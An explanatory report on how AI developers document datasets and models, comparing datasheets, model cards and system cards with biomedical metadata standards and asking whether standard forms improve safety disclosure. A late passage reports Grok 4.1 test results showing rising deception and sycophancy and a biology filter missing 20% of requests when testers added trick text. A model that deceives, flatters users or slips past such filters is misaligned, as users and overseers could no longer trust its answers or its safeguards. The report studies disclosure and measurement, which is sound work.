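# Datasheets, data statements and model cards: does a standard form make AI developers' safety disclosure better?

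## What datasheets, data statements and model cards are

Datasheets, data statements and model cards are documents in which AI developers describe what they built and how well it works. A datasheet covers a dataset, the collection of text, images or records that developers use to train or test a model. A data statement covers a dataset of language, and much of it describes the people who wrote, spoke or labelled the material. A model card covers the trained model. System cards, which came later, cover a model together with its safeguards and the product around it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of safety tests in system cards. All four kinds of document are usually voluntary.

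Datasheets, data statements and model cards, the first three such forms, date from 2017 to 2019, when several research groups, mostly in the United States, set out to make AI systems easier to inspect (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024, *Data Statements*). The groups were reacting to failures that came to light only after release. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation the vendors supplied gave buyers little chance of anticipating these failures.

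### Datasheets

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An engineer can look up what voltage a part tolerates before soldering it in. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with something similar. They circulated a draft in March 2018 and published the journal version in 2021.

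The analogy with electronics datasheets is loose. A buyer who doubts a resistor's stated tolerance can measure the resistor, but many of the questions on a dataset's datasheet concern purposes, consent and foreseeable harm, and readers often have to take the maker's word for the answers.

The 2021 version has 50 questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. Each group also ends with "Any other comments?", so a full datasheet has 57 prompts.

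| Group | Questions | One that bears on safety (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Who funded the dataset? |
| Composition | 15 | Could someone identify individual people from the data, alone or in combination with other data? |
| Collection process | 11 | Did the people concerned consent to the collection and use of their data? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Is the software that cleaned and labelled the data available? |
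| Uses | 5 | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? |
| Distribution | 6 | Do export controls or other regulatory restrictions apply? |
| Maintenance | 7 | Will the makers correct errors, and how will users hear of it? |

Nine of the 50 questions apply only to datasets that relate to people, which Gebru and colleagues take to include any text that people wrote. All nine, including the ones on notice and consent, would therefore apply to a company documenting the web text used to train a chatbot.

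Gebru and colleagues spent about two years developing the questions. They first filled in datasheets for two well-known older datasets, then gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies to see which ones worked poorly. They reworded questions that invited a simple yes or no. They also dropped a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, because the teams were more likely to answer such questions at the relevant stage of the dataset's life. After talking to lawyers, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked instead for facts that would help a reader judge compliance.

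The finding about the legal and ethical section is an early hint that a form's layout changes what people disclose on it, but Gebru and colleagues give no figures. It applies to safety disclosure only by analogy, because a product team describing a dataset is in a different position from an AI company telling the public what its model could help a criminal do.

### Data statements

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, worked on the narrower problem that language software tends to work best for people who resemble those in its training data, and picks up their prejudices. One of their examples is a program that rates how favourable a piece of writing is. It scored reviews of Mexican restaurants too low because its developers had built it on general web text, in which "Mexican" often appeared near negative words. Someone who knew where the text came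 from could work out the cause of the error.

Their model was the description of participants in psychological and medical studies. A data statement has nine fields:

- curation rationale: which texts the makers chose, and why;
- language variety: a standard code such as en-US, with a description in prose;
- speaker demographic: age, gender, ethnicity, native language and so on;
- annotator demographic: the same for the people who labelled the data, plus their training;
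- speech situation: time, place and intended audience;
- text characteristics: genre and topic;
- recording quality, for audio and video;
- other relevant information;
- a provenance appendix, with the data statements of any older datasets inside the new one.

Only the language code must come from a fixed set of permitted terms; the other entries are mostly free prose. The full data statement belongs in the paper that introduces the dataset or in a system's documentation, and later papers that use the dataset include a summary of 60 to 100 words. Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a data statement takes two to three hours once the facts have been collected, though collecting them may take far longer.

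They tried the form on a set of labels for about 19,000 tweets, made for research on detecting hate speech. The resulting statement lists the 16 expert annotators by age range, gender, ethnicity, native language and class. For the 1,065 crowdworkers who also labelled tweets, it gives the regions most of them came from and notes that nothing beyond country of residence is known. Disclosing this gap is useful because it shows readers that nobody can say whose sense of offence shaped a good part of the labels.

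The data statement form has grown since. In May 2020, 38 language researchers from 16 countries met online to write statements for 29 datasets, and McMillan-Major and colleagues studied the drafts. Writers had put general introductions in the first field because there was nowhere else for them. They had also used the recording-quality field for problems its inventors had not thought of, such as errors by software that reads scanned pages. Version 2 therefore has 15 fields, including a header, a summary and a section on limitations. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets*, set out Version 3, which has 17 fields. The two new ones are distribution and maintenance, which datasheets also cover.

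### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be much shorter, at one to two pages. Their card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that performance may vary with, such as groups of people, types of camera or lighting conditions.

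The central part of the card is the quantitative section, where the developer breaks test results down by those factors. Mitchell and colleagues show why this is useful with a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

Safety, meaning here the harm a model may do and how well its developer has guarded against it, falls mostly under the model card's ethical considerations section, which has good prompts. Under them, developers should say what risks the model carries, who might be harmed, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and what they did to reduce it. If they cannot determine the risks, they should say that they considered them and do not know.

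But the two worked examples fall well short of the prompts. Under this heading, the smile card has only two sentences, which say that the faces belong to celebrities and that nobody inferred anything new about them. The other card, for a model that scores the toxicity of online comments, lists five company values and states that the model does not use a user's history, for privacy reasons. Neither entry estimates the likelihood or size of any harm. The form's designers wrote both cards as demonstrations, so a heading with sensible prompts evidently does not guarantee an answer.

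The template also predates today's general-purpose models. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting test results on such models, criticizes it for lacking a dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. It adds that datasheets cannot fill this gap, because they document the dataset and give no consolidated account of a model's performance.

### System cards

A second limitation of model cards is that they describe a single model, while companies rarely release a model on its own. Meta pointed out in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that the same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and choose posts to recommend in another. A card about the classifier would leave out how these uses affect people. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues therefore proposed, in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, a document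 that describes the whole system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data. Meta's first such document explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed.

OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* uses the name rather differently. It is a safety report on a language model that also covers use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It lists 12 areas of risk, from false statements to weapons and cybersecurity, and draws on tests by more than 50 outside experts. It compares an early version of the model with the version OpenAI launched to show what the safety work changed. OpenAI states that the card is not comprehensive and that its examples are cherry-picked illustrations.

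Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the purpose of the wider scope. It describes a single model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards. A model card in Mitchell's sense would describe the two almost identically, yet the difference in safeguards matters a good deal to anyone worried about misuse.

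The drawback of such cards is their length. The card for the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong whose writer admits to skipping parts of the card. Anthropic also publishes short summaries, which look much more like the original model card. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) uses the same headings for each model, including release date, acceptable uses, training data, and testing methods and results.

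The topics under the testing heading still vary. Both summaries cover catastrophic risks, but the one for Claude Sonnet 5.5 also features political even-handedness and honesty, while the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 features election integrity and resistance to hidden instructions from attackers. For most other comparisons, a reader needs the full cards. This is direct evidence, though from only one company, that a developer can still choose what to report under a fixed heading.

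### Who writes them, and how standard they were meant to be

| Form | Main proposal | Writer | When | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Gebru and colleagues | The dataset's creators | They read most questions before collecting data and answer them stage by stage, the last ones before distribution | The creators themselves and people choosing a dataset; also policymakers, journalists and people in the data |
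| Data statement | Bender and Friedman | The dataset's creators | Alongside the dataset; the current guide advises a draft before collection | Researchers, developers, regulators, buyers and affected communities |
| Model card | Mitchell and colleagues | Whoever releases the model | At release, with an update for each new version | Developers, buyers, policymakers and people the model affects |
| System card | Alsallakh and colleagues | The company that runs the system | With updates as the system changes; AI companies now publish one for a new model | Experts and non-experts, in Meta's plan |

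In every row, the writer has the most to lose from an unflattering answer. The current guide to data statements partly addresses this. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend that someone from outside the project interview a member of it, treating each field as a question. They also want writers to state plainly what they do not know. But an interviewer can learn only what the developer is willing to tell.

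These forms are not rigid standards, as their designers said. Gebru and colleagues expected datasheets to vary by field and organisation. In their template, they invited dataset creators to add, revise or remove questions, and noted at the top that the questions are "not intended to serve as a checklist". They also wrote that creating a datasheet "is not intended to be automated", because the process is partly meant to make creators reflect on what they are doing, and perhaps do it differently.

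McMillan-Major and colleagues advise against using software to write data statements, because it distances the author from the data. They also advise against laying out the statements for software to read, because that would probably make them harder for people to read. They make an exception for the language codes, which would let a program find the languages that have no datasets. Other groups have nevertheless built machine-readable versions of these forms.

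Bender and Friedman imagined how a strict standard could go wrong, in a scenario they call plausible but not predictive. The main professional society for language technology proposes compulsory data statements in 2026 and adopts a strict standard two years later. Papers from under-represented regions become rarer because the society rejects many of them before review for missing or inadequate statements. Other researchers stop building new datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they can copy. Bender and Friedman did not oppose standards as such, but they wanted data statements to be widely used first, then given a standard form after a few years, and eventually required.

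Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would become standard, so that users could compare models, but they kept the format flexible to suit many kinds of model. They accepted that a card's accuracy would therefore depend on its author's honesty. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise the cards enough to prevent misleading results, and they also recommended outside audits.

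A standard form and good disclosure might occur together because the form prompts developers to include facts they would otherwise leave out, or because careful developers are more likely to use forms. Does the form of a document predict the quality of what a developer discloses in it, and does a more standard form improve that quality?

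## How strict a metadata standard can be, and what biomedical databases show

A standard form can be anything from a list of suggested questions to a program that rejects incomplete entries. Strict and loose forms catch different faults, so whether a form helps depends on how strict it is. The best measurements come from biology and medicine, where public databases hold millions of structured records. They apply to AI safety disclosure only by analogy, because a biologist describing a tissue sample may be careless but seldom has a reason to hide anything, while an AI developer sometimes does.

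### Six degrees of structure

Datasheets, model cards and database records all contain metadata, which is information that describes a dataset or model, such as its source, date, contents and limits. Suppose that a developer wants to tell the public that it tested a new model to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. An imaginary developer could do so at six degrees of structure, from the loosest to the strictest:

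| Degree | What the developer publishes | Faults that someone can now catch |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | "We tested the model thoroughly for biological risks and are comfortable releasing it." | Only what an expert reader happens to notice |
| Open questions | An answer to "Did you test whether the model helps people make biological weapons? How, and what did you find?" | An unanswered question |
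| Named fields | Separate entries for the tester, date, model version, safeguards, method and result | A particular missing fact, such as the model version |
| Controlled vocabulary | The same fields, but the entry under "safeguards" must be "on", "off" or "both" | Vague wording, such as "appropriately mitigated" |
| Validation | The same entries, after a program has checked them against the rules | Blank required fields, forbidden terms, and a test date earlier than the model itself |
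| Verification | The same entries, with the findings of an outsider who read the test logs or repeated the test | False entries |

A schema is a fixed list of named fields, with rules for what each may contain. Validation is an automatic check that an entry obeys those rules, while verification is a check by someone other than the author that the entry is true. An entry can pass validation and still be false. Suppose a developer tested its model with the safeguards on, so that the model refused most of the dangerous questions, but entered "off" in the safeguards field. The entry would pass validation because "off" is a permitted term there. Readers would conclude that the model knows little about pathogens, when in fact it had refused to answer.

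The six degrees do not strictly build on one another, because an outsider can verify a claim made in free prose if it is specific enough. An auditor with access to the logs can check a date, a model version and a setting, but not a word like "thoroughly". Named fields make verification easier, but they are not necessary for it.

A strict standard can also leave a developer with no accurate term to choose. If a developer switched off some safeguards and left others running, "on", "off" and "both" are all inaccurate, so it must either pick a misleading term or break the rule.

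### Where real standards stand

The datasheet consists of open questions. The data statement and the original model card have named fields, or at least named sections, which writers fill mostly with prose. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download, uses cards with a short machine-readable header, which has entries such as licence and language, followed by free text. A statement about biological weapons would go in the free text, where writers choose their own headings. Researchers have counted 947 different section names in model cards.

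Croissant, a format for describing datasets, is much stricter. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, built it on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites already use to describe their contents to search engines. Its four layers cover general facts, such as the dataset's name and licence; the files; how the records inside them are organised; and matters specific to machine learning, such as which data is for training and which for testing. The specification marks each general property as required, recommended or optional. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues explain in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) that the format is meant to make datasets easy to find and to load straight into the software that trains models.

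An extension to Croissant covers responsible AI, including how the makers collected and labelled the data, its limitations and its intended uses. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields in the current version, 10 in the core and 20 in the extension. The core fields include the licence and language, which have constrained values, while many of the responsible-AI fields hold long prose. Croissant therefore constrains the facts a computer needs to load the data much more tightly than those a reader needs to judge the data's risks.

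A practical reason for this is that no program can work out from a folder of images whether the people in them consented. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a program that generates the technical parts of a Croissant file from the data itself but includes the responsible-AI fields only if the user supplies them.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made the responsible-AI fields compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026. Many authors will have to report information they would otherwise have left out. Arda and colleagues checked 102 papers about AI datasets against the schema and found nothing to enter in 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields, compared with 11.9% of the core ones. In a larger set of 602 papers, over 90% discussed the dataset's limitations, but fewer than a quarter said when its makers collected the data. These findings are direct evidence about AI documentation, but they concern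 datasets rather than safety tests. They also describe papers, so they cannot show whether the new rule will produce better answers.

Biologists have more experience with such rules. In 2001 the Microarray Gene Expression Data Society drew up the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment, or MIAME. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, and its results mean little unless the reader knows what the sample was and how the laboratory treated it. MIAME lists what researchers should report, much like medical journals' checklists for articles. A paper on *MiMiR*, a microarray database, explains that separate standards supply the file format and the controlled vocabulary. In *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories* (2004), Ball, Brazma and colleagues urged journals to require authors to deposit their data in public databases.

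According to a 2008 paper on *MiMiR*, most microarray databases were "MIAME-compliant", which meant only that they were designed to hold the required information. Many did not enforce the standard, and the data they received often came with minimal experimental detail.

The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model is stricter than any of these. Hospitals record the same illness in different ways, so a hospital that adopts OMOP converts its patient records into a shared set of tables and terms. Software then runs thousands of checks of three kinds. *Transforming Primary Care Data Into the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership* quotes Kahn and colleagues' definitions of them. Conformance is whether the data follow the required format, completeness is how often values are present, whatever they are, and plausibility is whether the values are believable.

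*Harmonizing patient health data into the OMOP common data model* describes plausibility checks, which can flag an invalid date or a laboratory result outside any realistic range. *INSPIRE datahub* gives the example of flagging a man's record that lists a condition only women get. Such checks are the closest validation comes to testing whether data are true. On an AI developer's form, a similar check would catch a claim that a model refused 120 out of 100 dangerous requests, but it would miss an invented figure within the plausible range.

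High scores on these checks need careful reading. In *Evaluating the impact of OMOP-CDM on data quality insight generation* (2026), a set of hospital records on respiratory disease passed 2,269 of 2,344 checks. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* (2026) reports 100% for completeness, but the checks accept an empty value wherever the data model allows one. If all the safety fields on a form were optional, an AI developer could likewise leave them blank and still score 100%.

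### What 11.4 million sample records contain

Gonçalves and Musen (2019) carried out the largest test of how people fill in such forms, in *The variable quality of metadata about biological samples used in biomedical experiments*. They examined two databases that describe the material used in experiments, such as a piece of lung from a patient or a culture of bacteria. BioSample, run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), held 6.6 million records when they copied it in 2017. The similarly named BioSamples, run by the European Bioinformatics Institute (EBI), held 4.8 million.

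NCBI set up BioSample partly to standardise such descriptions. It has 104 "packages", each a schema for one type of sample. The human package, for example, requires the age, sex and tissue, along with two facts about the sample's origin. But 85% of the records used the Generic package, which requires nothing. Submitters could also add their own fields. They had invented 18,198 field names, compared with 452 in NCBI's official dictionary, including "Altitude (m)" where the dictionary has "altitude".

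Gonçalves and Musen then tested whether the entries in official fields followed NCBI's rules, using five types of field that a program can check. For fields that take terms from an ontology (a controlled vocabulary that also records how its terms relate to one another), they looked for an exact match with a term, a synonym or an identifier.

| Type of field | Example | Entries tested | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
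| Fixed list | Dominant hand: left, right or ambidextrous | 4,165,320 | 92% |
| Whole number | Code number of the host species | 163,535 | 74% |
| Date | Collection date | About 1 million | 74% |
| Ontology term | Disease, from the Human Disease Ontology | 1,976,642 | 32% |
| True or false | Smoker | 7,585 | 27% |

Some of the invalid entries are nonsense. Under "sex", submitters entered "Department I of Internal Medicine" and "Sexual equality". But many others would tell a human reader what they need to know. "Lung_squamous_carcinoma" failed because of its underscores. Under "smoker", where NCBI allowed only true or false, people wrote "ex-smoker" and "never smoker", which are more informative than the permitted answers. One field, "medication code", had no valid entries at all. NCBI required a whole number without explaining why, and submitters gave the names of drugs.

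Conversely, a valid entry may contain no information. The permitted terms for sex included "missing", "not collected" and "not applicable", so the 92% for fixed lists includes an unknown number of entries like these. The percentages measure whether entries follow the schema, which is a poor guide to how much someone who wanted to reuse the data could learn from a record.

Gonçalves and Musen found that records using a specific package had lower validity than the database as a whole for every type of field except dates, where the difference was only 1%. The gap was large for fixed lists, whole numbers and true-or-false fields. They had expected submitters who took the trouble to choose a specific package to produce better metadata. If strict forms made people careful, or careful people sought out strict forms, these records should have been more valid.

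The comparison has weaknesses, though. NCBI's web form does not offer the Generic package, so many of the Generic records probably arrived by another route, such as a transfer from an older database. Gonçalves and Musen considered this explanation. Nearly all submissions before 2013 were Generic, as one would expect if it were right, but so were 75% to 80% of those from 2014 to 2017. They did not adjust for the route, the laboratory or the type of sample, any of which could account for the gap. They also measured whether entries were valid, but did not report how many required fields people left empty. People using a specific package might record more facts, even if more of their entries break the rules.

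Making a field required does get people to fill it in, but many of the entries give no real information. Quiñones, Liou and colleagues (2020), in *METAGENOTE*, looked at a package for laboratory animals in which the animal's developmental stage is a required field. Of 179,373 entries, 18,309 were "missing", 16,856 were "not collected" and 16,209 were "not applicable", together 29% of the total. Optional fields in other packages were filled in much less often. Only 3.6% of the samples in one package listed the host tissue, and about 18% of those in another listed the host's diet. Requiring an entry therefore seems to help, but less than the number of filled fields suggests. An AI developer required to complete a field on biological-weapons tests could likewise write "not applicable".

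More recent figures for BioSample are no better. Ikeda, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of biological terms using large language models*, counted 76,282 field names in June 2024, three-quarters of which occurred in only one project. Submitters had entered the name of one common laboratory cell line under 27 headings. Of 595,177 human samples with a disease entry, only a quarter had one that matched a label in the prescribed ontology. One record has a field named "TODO: TAG NAME" with the value "TODO: TAG VALUE", apparently because someone submitted the template without filling it in.

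The European database shows that editors can improve metadata. EBI's curators use software to translate submitters' wording into ontology terms, and they remove empty values such as "N/A". The database defines only three fields. Gonçalves and Musen found that 87% of organism entries, 90% of sex entries and nearly all material entries had valid values, and they judged the metadata significantly better than NCBI's.

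That verdict is generous, because the three fields are among the easiest to standardise and account for only 11% of the entries in the database. Submitters entered the other 89% under 29,751 field names of their own, and nobody checked them. Only 1% of the records have any entry for material. Curation evidently works on the fields that curators attend to. An office that curated AI developers' model cards in the same way could make the release dates and licences uniform but leave the accounts of safety tests unchanged.

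### Valid entries that are false

Gonçalves and Musen could not tell whether an entry was true, because they had only the records. In *Whose sample is it anyway?*, Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016) found a way to check one field, the sex of the person each sample came from. They took 70 published datasets of human gene activity, with 4,160 samples, in which researchers had recorded this field. The recorded sex can be checked against the activity of three genes, because XIST is normally active only in women and the other two, on the Y chromosome, are active only in men.

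The sex label contradicted the genes in 83 samples. These were 2% of the samples, but they came from 32 of the 70 datasets (46%). "Male" and "female" are both permitted terms, so a validation program would have accepted these records.

Toker and colleagues could identify the likely cause of some mismatches. Four laboratories had studied brain tissue from the same collection of people, and two of the resulting datasets contained mismatches. These involved different people in each dataset, and the same people were labelled correctly in the other datasets. Their recorded sex was therefore probably right, and someone had mixed up the samples. The true number of mix-ups must be higher, since this method cannot detect a swap between two people of the same sex.

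Outsiders could check the labels against the gene data because the researchers had published both. A model card seldom comes with comparable evidence. To check an entry about biological-weapons tests, an outsider would need the test logs or access to the model, and only the developer can grant access to a version without safeguards.

### Software that restricts what people enter

NCBI published rules for BioSample, but Gonçalves and Musen found that it did not seem to enforce them when people submitted records. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, does enforce its rules. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Miron, Gonçalves and Musen, 2020) describes an entry system with drop-down menus, yes-or-no buttons and automatic error messages. People must fix a record's errors before they can submit it, and staff can then review it by hand.

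In 302,091 records, every true-or-false entry, whole number, date and age was in the correct format. The schema enforced a fixed list of values for nine fields, and none of them contained a value from outside its list. Results were worse where the rules were only advisory. The field for observational study design also has a fixed list, but the schema did not enforce it, and 5,343 records had a value that was not on the list. The register recommends standard medical terms for the condition under study, but only 62% of entries matched the main vocabulary. The text box for eligibility criteria comes with the expected layout already in it, but 39% of records did not follow that layout.

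The contrast with BioSample, where 27% of true-or-false entries were valid, is hard to interpret, because US law requires many trials to be registered and sponsors may take more care for that reason. The differences within the register are more persuasive. The same people filled in the enforced and unenforced fields of a record, so differences in diligence cannot easily explain the gap, although the unenforced fields also tend to be harder to fill in. The register also allows a before-and-after comparison. Of 192,985 trials that started before January 2017, 6,834 lacked an entry for the study model, meaning how the trial assigns people to treatments. A new federal rule then made that entry compulsory, the register updated its system, and none of the 46,289 later trials lacked it.

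Musen's group at Stanford has built a general tool of this kind, the CEDAR (Center for Expanded Data Annotation and Retrieval) Workbench. Researchers in a community use it to design a template, and they can link each field to part of an ontology. Someone filling in a tissue field, for example, then picks from a list of recognised anatomical terms, which prevents misspellings and private abbreviations.

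CEDAR also tries to reduce the work of entering metadata. In *Using association rule mining and ontologies to generate metadata recommendations* (2019), Martínez-Romero, O'Connor and colleagues blame poor metadata largely on scientists seeing it as a burden with no benefit to themselves. Their software suggests values based on patterns in earlier records. If the disease is meningitis, for instance, it suggests "brain" for the tissue.

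They tested the software on human samples from BioSample by hiding an entry and checking how high the software ranked it among its suggestions. The software would score 1 if it always ranked the hidden value first, and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. When the entries were ontology terms and four other fields were already filled in, the software scored 0.81, while a simple method that always suggests the most common value scored 0.27. With no other fields filled in, the software did slightly worse than the simple method, scoring 0.32 against 0.39.

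The test counted a suggestion as correct if it matched what the original submitter had entered, so the score measures agreement with past records, not whether those records were true. Such suggestions could be risky in safety disclosure. A developer completing a form on a novel model would see the answers that other developers usually give, and accepting them would be easier than investigating. The resulting entries would be complete, valid and uniform even if nobody had tested the model.

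### Repairing old records with language models

Restrictions on entry don't fix the millions of records that already exist. In *Toward total recall*, Sundaram, Gonçalves and Musen (2026) tried to repair 4,800 of them with OpenAI's GPT-4. The records were on lung, liver and ovarian cancer. Half came from BioSample and half from the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), an NCBI database where descriptions are often long free text. GPT-4 rewrote the records under two sets of instructions. One included NCBI's data dictionary, which describes the fields and their formats, and the other included a CEDAR template, which limits the tissue field to terms from an anatomy ontology.

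The researchers then searched for tissues such as "lung" and "blood" and measured recall, the share of relevant records that a search finds.

| Records | Original | GPT-4 with data dictionary | GPT-4 with CEDAR template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioSample | 20% | 21% | 82% |
| GEO | 15% | 3% | 44% |

With the template, average recall across both databases rose from 17.65% to 62.87%. Precision, the share of retrieved records that are relevant, rose from 58% to 66%. The same language model barely improved the results, or made them worse, when it had only the dictionary. It changed one lung-cancer record to "NSCLC tumor" (non-small cell lung cancer), a reasonable description that a search for "lung" would miss.

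This is some of the clearest evidence that a stricter form can cause an improvement, because the researchers gave the same model the same records and varied the guidance. However, the improvement is narrow, and Musen's group was testing its own templates. They tested only the tissue field and counted only exact matches, which favours a template with fixed terms. No expert had labelled all the records, so they built the answer key from simple rules, such as labelling a sample "lung" if that word appeared in its tissue field, and checked 5% of it by hand. The results for GEO were not statistically significant. GPT-4 also introduced errors, sometimes changing a correct "blood" to "lung", probably because lungs were mentioned elsewhere in the record.

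Ikeda and colleagues had experts produce the answer key for a similar task, identifying the cell line in 600 human samples. An older rule-based program correctly identified 72% of the cell lines, and 90% of the identifications it made were correct. With the help of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, those figures rose to 93% and 92%. The researchers used a conventional program to match names to ontology terms, because language models often made up the terms' identifiers.

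Arda and colleagues had 24 systems fill in all 30 Croissant fields for papers about AI datasets. In 11 of the systems, a language model read the whole paper and answered in a single pass, while the other 13 split the task into several steps. Fewer than 1% of the resulting files broke the schema's rules, but even the best system in their ranking, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 0.709 out of 1 for content. A file could therefore pass validation even though a fair part of its content was wrong or incomplete. The score is somewhat harsh, because the short fields needed an exact match, and newer models may well do better.

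The form itself caused some of the difficulty. When Arda and colleagues asked people to judge the entries for "publisher", they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Some took the publisher to be the website that hosts the dataset, others the conference where the paper appeared or the authors' university. Agreement was also low on several of the long responsible-AI fields, such as the one on how the makers analysed the labels. An AI developer's form with a field for "external testing" would need to define "external" carefully, because otherwise the word would cover both a paid contractor and a government institute.

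The single-pass systems' scores also depended on how well the papers were documented, falling steadily from the best-documented to the worst. A paper's length made no measurable difference. Arda and colleagues told the models to leave a field empty when the paper did not contain the answer. That is the right instruction for safety disclosure too, because a model that filled such gaps with likely answers would hide what the developer had failed to report.

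## What good safety disclosure is, how it is scored, and what "predicts" means

To find out whether a standard form improves safety disclosure, researchers need a way to tell good disclosure from bad. Counting the entries that follow a schema's rules, as the studies of biomedical databases mostly did, is not enough.

### Five dimensions of quality

A good disclosure is complete, specific, accurate, reproducible and useful for a decision. The table gives invented examples from a developer that tested its model's knowledge of biology. In these examples, the form requires the developer to report who ran the test, which model version they used, which safeguards were on, how many questions there were, and the result.

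| Dimension | A sentence that passes | A sentence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Our staff put 200 questions about pathogens to the release version, with its safeguards off, and it answered 94 correctly." | "The release version answered 94 questions about pathogens correctly." |
| Specific | "With safeguards on, the model refused 93 of 100 requests for help with growing a dangerous virus." | "The model reliably refuses dangerous requests." |
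| Accurate | "The model refused 93 of 100 requests," if the test logs show 93 refusals | The same sentence, if the logs show 78 |
| Reproducible | "We used a public test, and our code, prompts and settings are online." | "We used an internal set of questions." |
| Useful for a decision | "Biology students score 60% on this test. We decided beforehand that a model scoring less could go out with our standard safeguards. Ours scored 47%." | "The model scored 47%, up from 41% for our previous model." |

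Completeness is the share of a form's required items that a document addresses, so a document can be fully complete even if the form has no questions about safety.

Accuracy is the only one of the five that nobody can judge from the document alone, so its passing and failing sentences are identical.

An accurate statement can still mislead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at this. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single right answer. When SecureBio ran a harder version, in which the model must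 pick all the right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used, and SecureBio recommended the harder one only after the report came out, so this was not concealment, but readers had no warning that the easier version might be unable to tell the two models apart.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that specific figures can be of little use for a decision. It compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was better but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

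The figures in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) are specific but hard to reproduce. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, found that the model answered 7% of requests that broke its safety policy in one mode and 5% in the other. A filter meant to block restricted biology questions missed 3% of them, or 20% when testers added text designed to trick it. The 20% figure is especially useful because people who want to misuse a model will probably try such tricks. But the 7% and 5% come from an internal set of requests, with another AI model grading the answers, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

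A developer can make a good disclosure about an unsafe model. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, the same card shows that Grok 4.1 was less honest than Grok 4. Its deception rate on one test rose from 43% to 49% in one mode and 46% in the other. Its score for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and 0.23. xAI should get credit for publishing these results on any measure of disclosure quality, because they give users a reason to be careful.

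### Yes-or-no questions: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard that researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it after release.

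Only ten of the 100 fall under the headings "risks" and "model mitigations", though others also bear on safety, such as those on monitoring for misuse. Nine concern computing power and its environmental effects. The total therefore measures openness in general, and a company could raise its score considerably without disclosing anything more about safety.

Each indicator has a rule and an example answer. The *xAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the reasons for xAI's scores. xAI had announced that it trained its Grok 3 model with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", which earned no points because the rule requires an amount. The example answer gives 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). xAI had also said that its computing cluster had 200,000 chips, but this earned no points because it was unclear whether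 xAI had used all of them for Grok 3.

Other points are easier to earn. A company earns one by saying which of several methods it uses to acquire training data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* shows that Meta earned this point with two sentences, in which it said it uses public data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts.

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues made several rules stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities in broad terms, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. To earn a point for reproducibility, it has to publish the code and prompts behind its tests, which only IBM did for its risk tests. This rule suits most tests, but a developer would lose the point for withholding questions about making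 biological weapons, which it has good reason to do.

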